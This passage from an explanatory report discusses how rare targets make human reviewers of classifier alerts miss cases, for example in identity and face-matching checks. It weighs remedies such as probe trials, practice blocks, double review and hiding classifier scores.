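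*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether probes also help people find real targets. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection, whether the researchers scattered them as probes or grouped them in one block with targets in half the displays.

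The other experiments had two possible targets, a T and an O, and mixed 50 probes with 150 ordinary displays. In the third, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, the share of ordinary targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In the fourth, with 81 people, it rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms didn't increase significantly in either. The gains are useful, but people still missed about a quarter of the targets.

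The gain depended heavily on which letter appeared in the probes. When every probe contained the same letter, people found more of that letter but no more of the other. In the fourth experiment, 80% of the probes used one letter and 20% used the other. Detection of the more common probe letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the less common one rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

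Eye tracking suggests that probes work by teaching people where to look. Probes reduced the share of targets that people never looked at from 17.8% to 12.5%, but made no significant difference to how often people looked at a target and failed to recognise it. People also looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the probes, such as a T.

This is a serious limitation when new generators change what targets look like. If an identity checker's probes all come from last year's face-swapping tools, reviewers will learn to look for the flaws those tools produce. The operator should keep adding newly confirmed targets to the probes, especially those the classifier or reviewers missed at first. The first targets from a new generator will still arrive before the operator has any examples to use as probes.

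Becker and colleagues chose letters with no features in common as targets, which may make this limitation look worse than it is. Their results don't show whether varied probes could help people find other members of a broader category, such as weapons. An operator can test this by leaving one generator out of the regular probes and occasionally checking how many of its items reviewers find.

Probes also take up reviewers' time. Adding one for every three alerts in version A, the ratio used with the two-letter targets, would raise the share of targets that reviewers see from 8.3% to about 31%, as before the flood. But a quarter of all reviews would then go to probes, whose answers the operator already knows. A team that checks alerts in order of arrival and can't reach them all would find about 17% fewer real targets, even if its detection rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, as in the eye-tracking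 experiment.

Ranking alerts by score also makes targets more common among those reviewed. About a quarter of the 30,000 highest-scoring alerts in version A are true, so a team that checks only those needs far fewer probes. The operator should shuffle each batch, because otherwise reviewers will see few targets towards the end.

### High-prevalence practice and double review

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect in experiments published in 2007. Only bursts of practice with common targets helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People searched 1,000 baggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten practice blocks of 40 images, where half the images contained a target and people received feedback. Misses in the main task then fell to the level normally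 seen when targets are common.

The practice also increased false alarms, so people had mostly become more willing to report a target. In later studies with cytologists and newly trained airport screeners, similar practice also improved sensitivity. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a high-prevalence block fades within a few dozen trials, so the effect of one practice session at the start of a shift is unlikely to last through the first half of the shift.

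A second reviewer can reduce misses only if they also see the items that the first rejected. Many teams double-check only the items that the first reviewer confirmed, which removes false alarms but can't recover a miss. If two people check every item and either can flag it, reviewers who each miss 30% of targets would together miss only 9%, provided their misses were independent. But rare targets make both reviewers stricter, and they may find the same items difficult. Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it as well. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which double review did reduce the effect of rarity on misses, so the evidence is mixed.

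Chen and Howe compared double review with inserted targets at the same workload. In one condition, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours that were hard to distinguish from the background, people probably found more targets when extra ones were inserted, but the false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with targets from images without them, was about the same. Chen and Howe recommended against trying the method in clinics.

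Their result differs from that of Becker and colleagues probably because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it. Many triage targets are more like the simulated tumours, since a reviewer can study a convincing fake passport and still be unsure. An operator who introduces probes should therefore measure false alarms as well as misses.

Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at. Asking people to pick the item most like a target did eliminate it, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. Rewards are more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, though prevalence still had more influence than reward.

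### Fake identity documents and face matches

The experiments closest to an identity gate used photographs of faces. Weatherford and colleagues showed students a face beside an identity card and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. The pictures showed different people in 20%, 50% or 80% of pairs in the first experiment, and in 10%, 50% or 90% in the other two. Students missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare.

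Feedback generally made the problem worse. In the second experiment, prevalence affected accuracy only when students received feedback. In the third, more realistic experiment, students compared a student card with a selfie taken at least a year before the controlled photograph, and their criterion shifted even without feedback. Students also became somewhat worse at telling matches from mismatches when mismatches were rare, an effect the meta-analysis did not find for visual search in general.

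Weatherford and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of real passengers present someone else's document, so their experiments may understate the problem. The experiments could also overstate it if students working for course credit are less careful than professional checkers. None of the experiments described here tested people on rare deepfakes. A deepfake can closely match the photograph on a stolen document, so a reviewer has to look for signs of manipulation instead of differences between two faces. Rare deepfakes probably shift reviewers' criterion in the same direction, but the size of the shift may differ.

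Reviewers may also receive harder cases as the classifier improves. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of similar-looking people whom commercial face-recognition software had wrongly matched. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occur only at fairly lenient settings, but 21% of those that remain at much stricter settings, where the software wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs.

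The stricter setting is still much safer overall because, although reviewers do worse on each remaining case, they see far fewer false matches. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. At a setting that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, it would pass 1,000 false matches to reviewers, who would accept nearly 90 at the error rates in the study. At one in 100,000, it would pass only ten, and reviewers would accept about two.

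The choice of software also affected reviewers' accuracy. At the strictest settings, volunteers made significantly more mistakes on false matches from two of the four algorithms than on those from the other two, although all four algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may rely on features more like those people use, so both mistake the same faces for matches. A buyer should therefore test reviewers on the errors made by each product it is considering.

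These error rates don't predict performance when impostors are rare, because nine of the 12 pairs each volunteer saw were mismatches. That may have encouraged people to answer "different", and they recognised only 67% of the genuine matches. The researchers also hid the software's decisions, which reviewers can often see in their jobs.

### How classifier and reviewer errors combine

A gate finds a target only if the classifier flags it and the reviewer then recognises it. If the hypothetical classifier catches 90% of targets and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the gate finds 81%. If rare targets make reviewers so strict that they recognise only 70%, the gate finds 63%, even though the classifier's true positive rate hasn't changed.

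A stricter standard also reduces false accusations. The table assumes that reviewers check every alert and that their own d′ on alerts is 2.5.

| Queue | Share of flagged targets that reviewers recognise | Targets confirmed | Non-targets wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 90% | 8,100 | 2,200 |
| Version B | 90% | 8,100 | 24,500 |
| Version B | 70% | 6,300 | 5,300 |

If reviewers keep their old standard in version B, they catch 1,800 more targets but wrongly confirm about 19,200 more items. That could be far too many if confirmation leads straight to a closed account or a police report. If it leads to a second check, the operator can ask the first reviewers to forward anything doubtful. About a quarter of the items the second reviewers see would then be targets, which would make them less prone to the low-prevalence effect.

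Reviewers may also rely on the classifier too much or too little. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier work in which people overrode face-recognition software's correct decisions and missed its mistakes. When most alerts are false, reviewers may start treating flags as meaningless, as Axelsson predicted for security officers. But a very high score could still sway them, as it could sway audit labellers.

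The operator can reduce both problems by hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The software can then combine the score and the judgement, or send strong disagreements to a second person. This preserves any evidence the score contains that the reviewer lacks. Edakoth and colleagues cite face recognition studies that combined independent decisions by people and software to improve accuracy.

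Targets are especially rare in the samples that audit labellers review. The audit of version A described earlier mixes 1,000 flagged items with 10,000 unflagged ones, and only about 85 of the 11,000 are targets. If labellers overlook 30% of the targets, estimated precision will be 5.8% instead of 8.3%, and the estimated number of targets the classifier missed will be about 690 instead of 980. The estimated true positive rate will still be 90% if labellers overlook the same share of flagged and unflagged targets. But unflagged targets are probably harder to recognise, in which case the estimate will be too high.

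Adding 200 known targets to the audit would increase the work by only 2%. If labellers found 140 of them, the operator could estimate that labellers recognise about 70% of targets (95% interval roughly 64% to 76%) and correct the audit's totals accordingly. The known targets should include some that the classifier missed, or the correction will be too small for the unflagged items.
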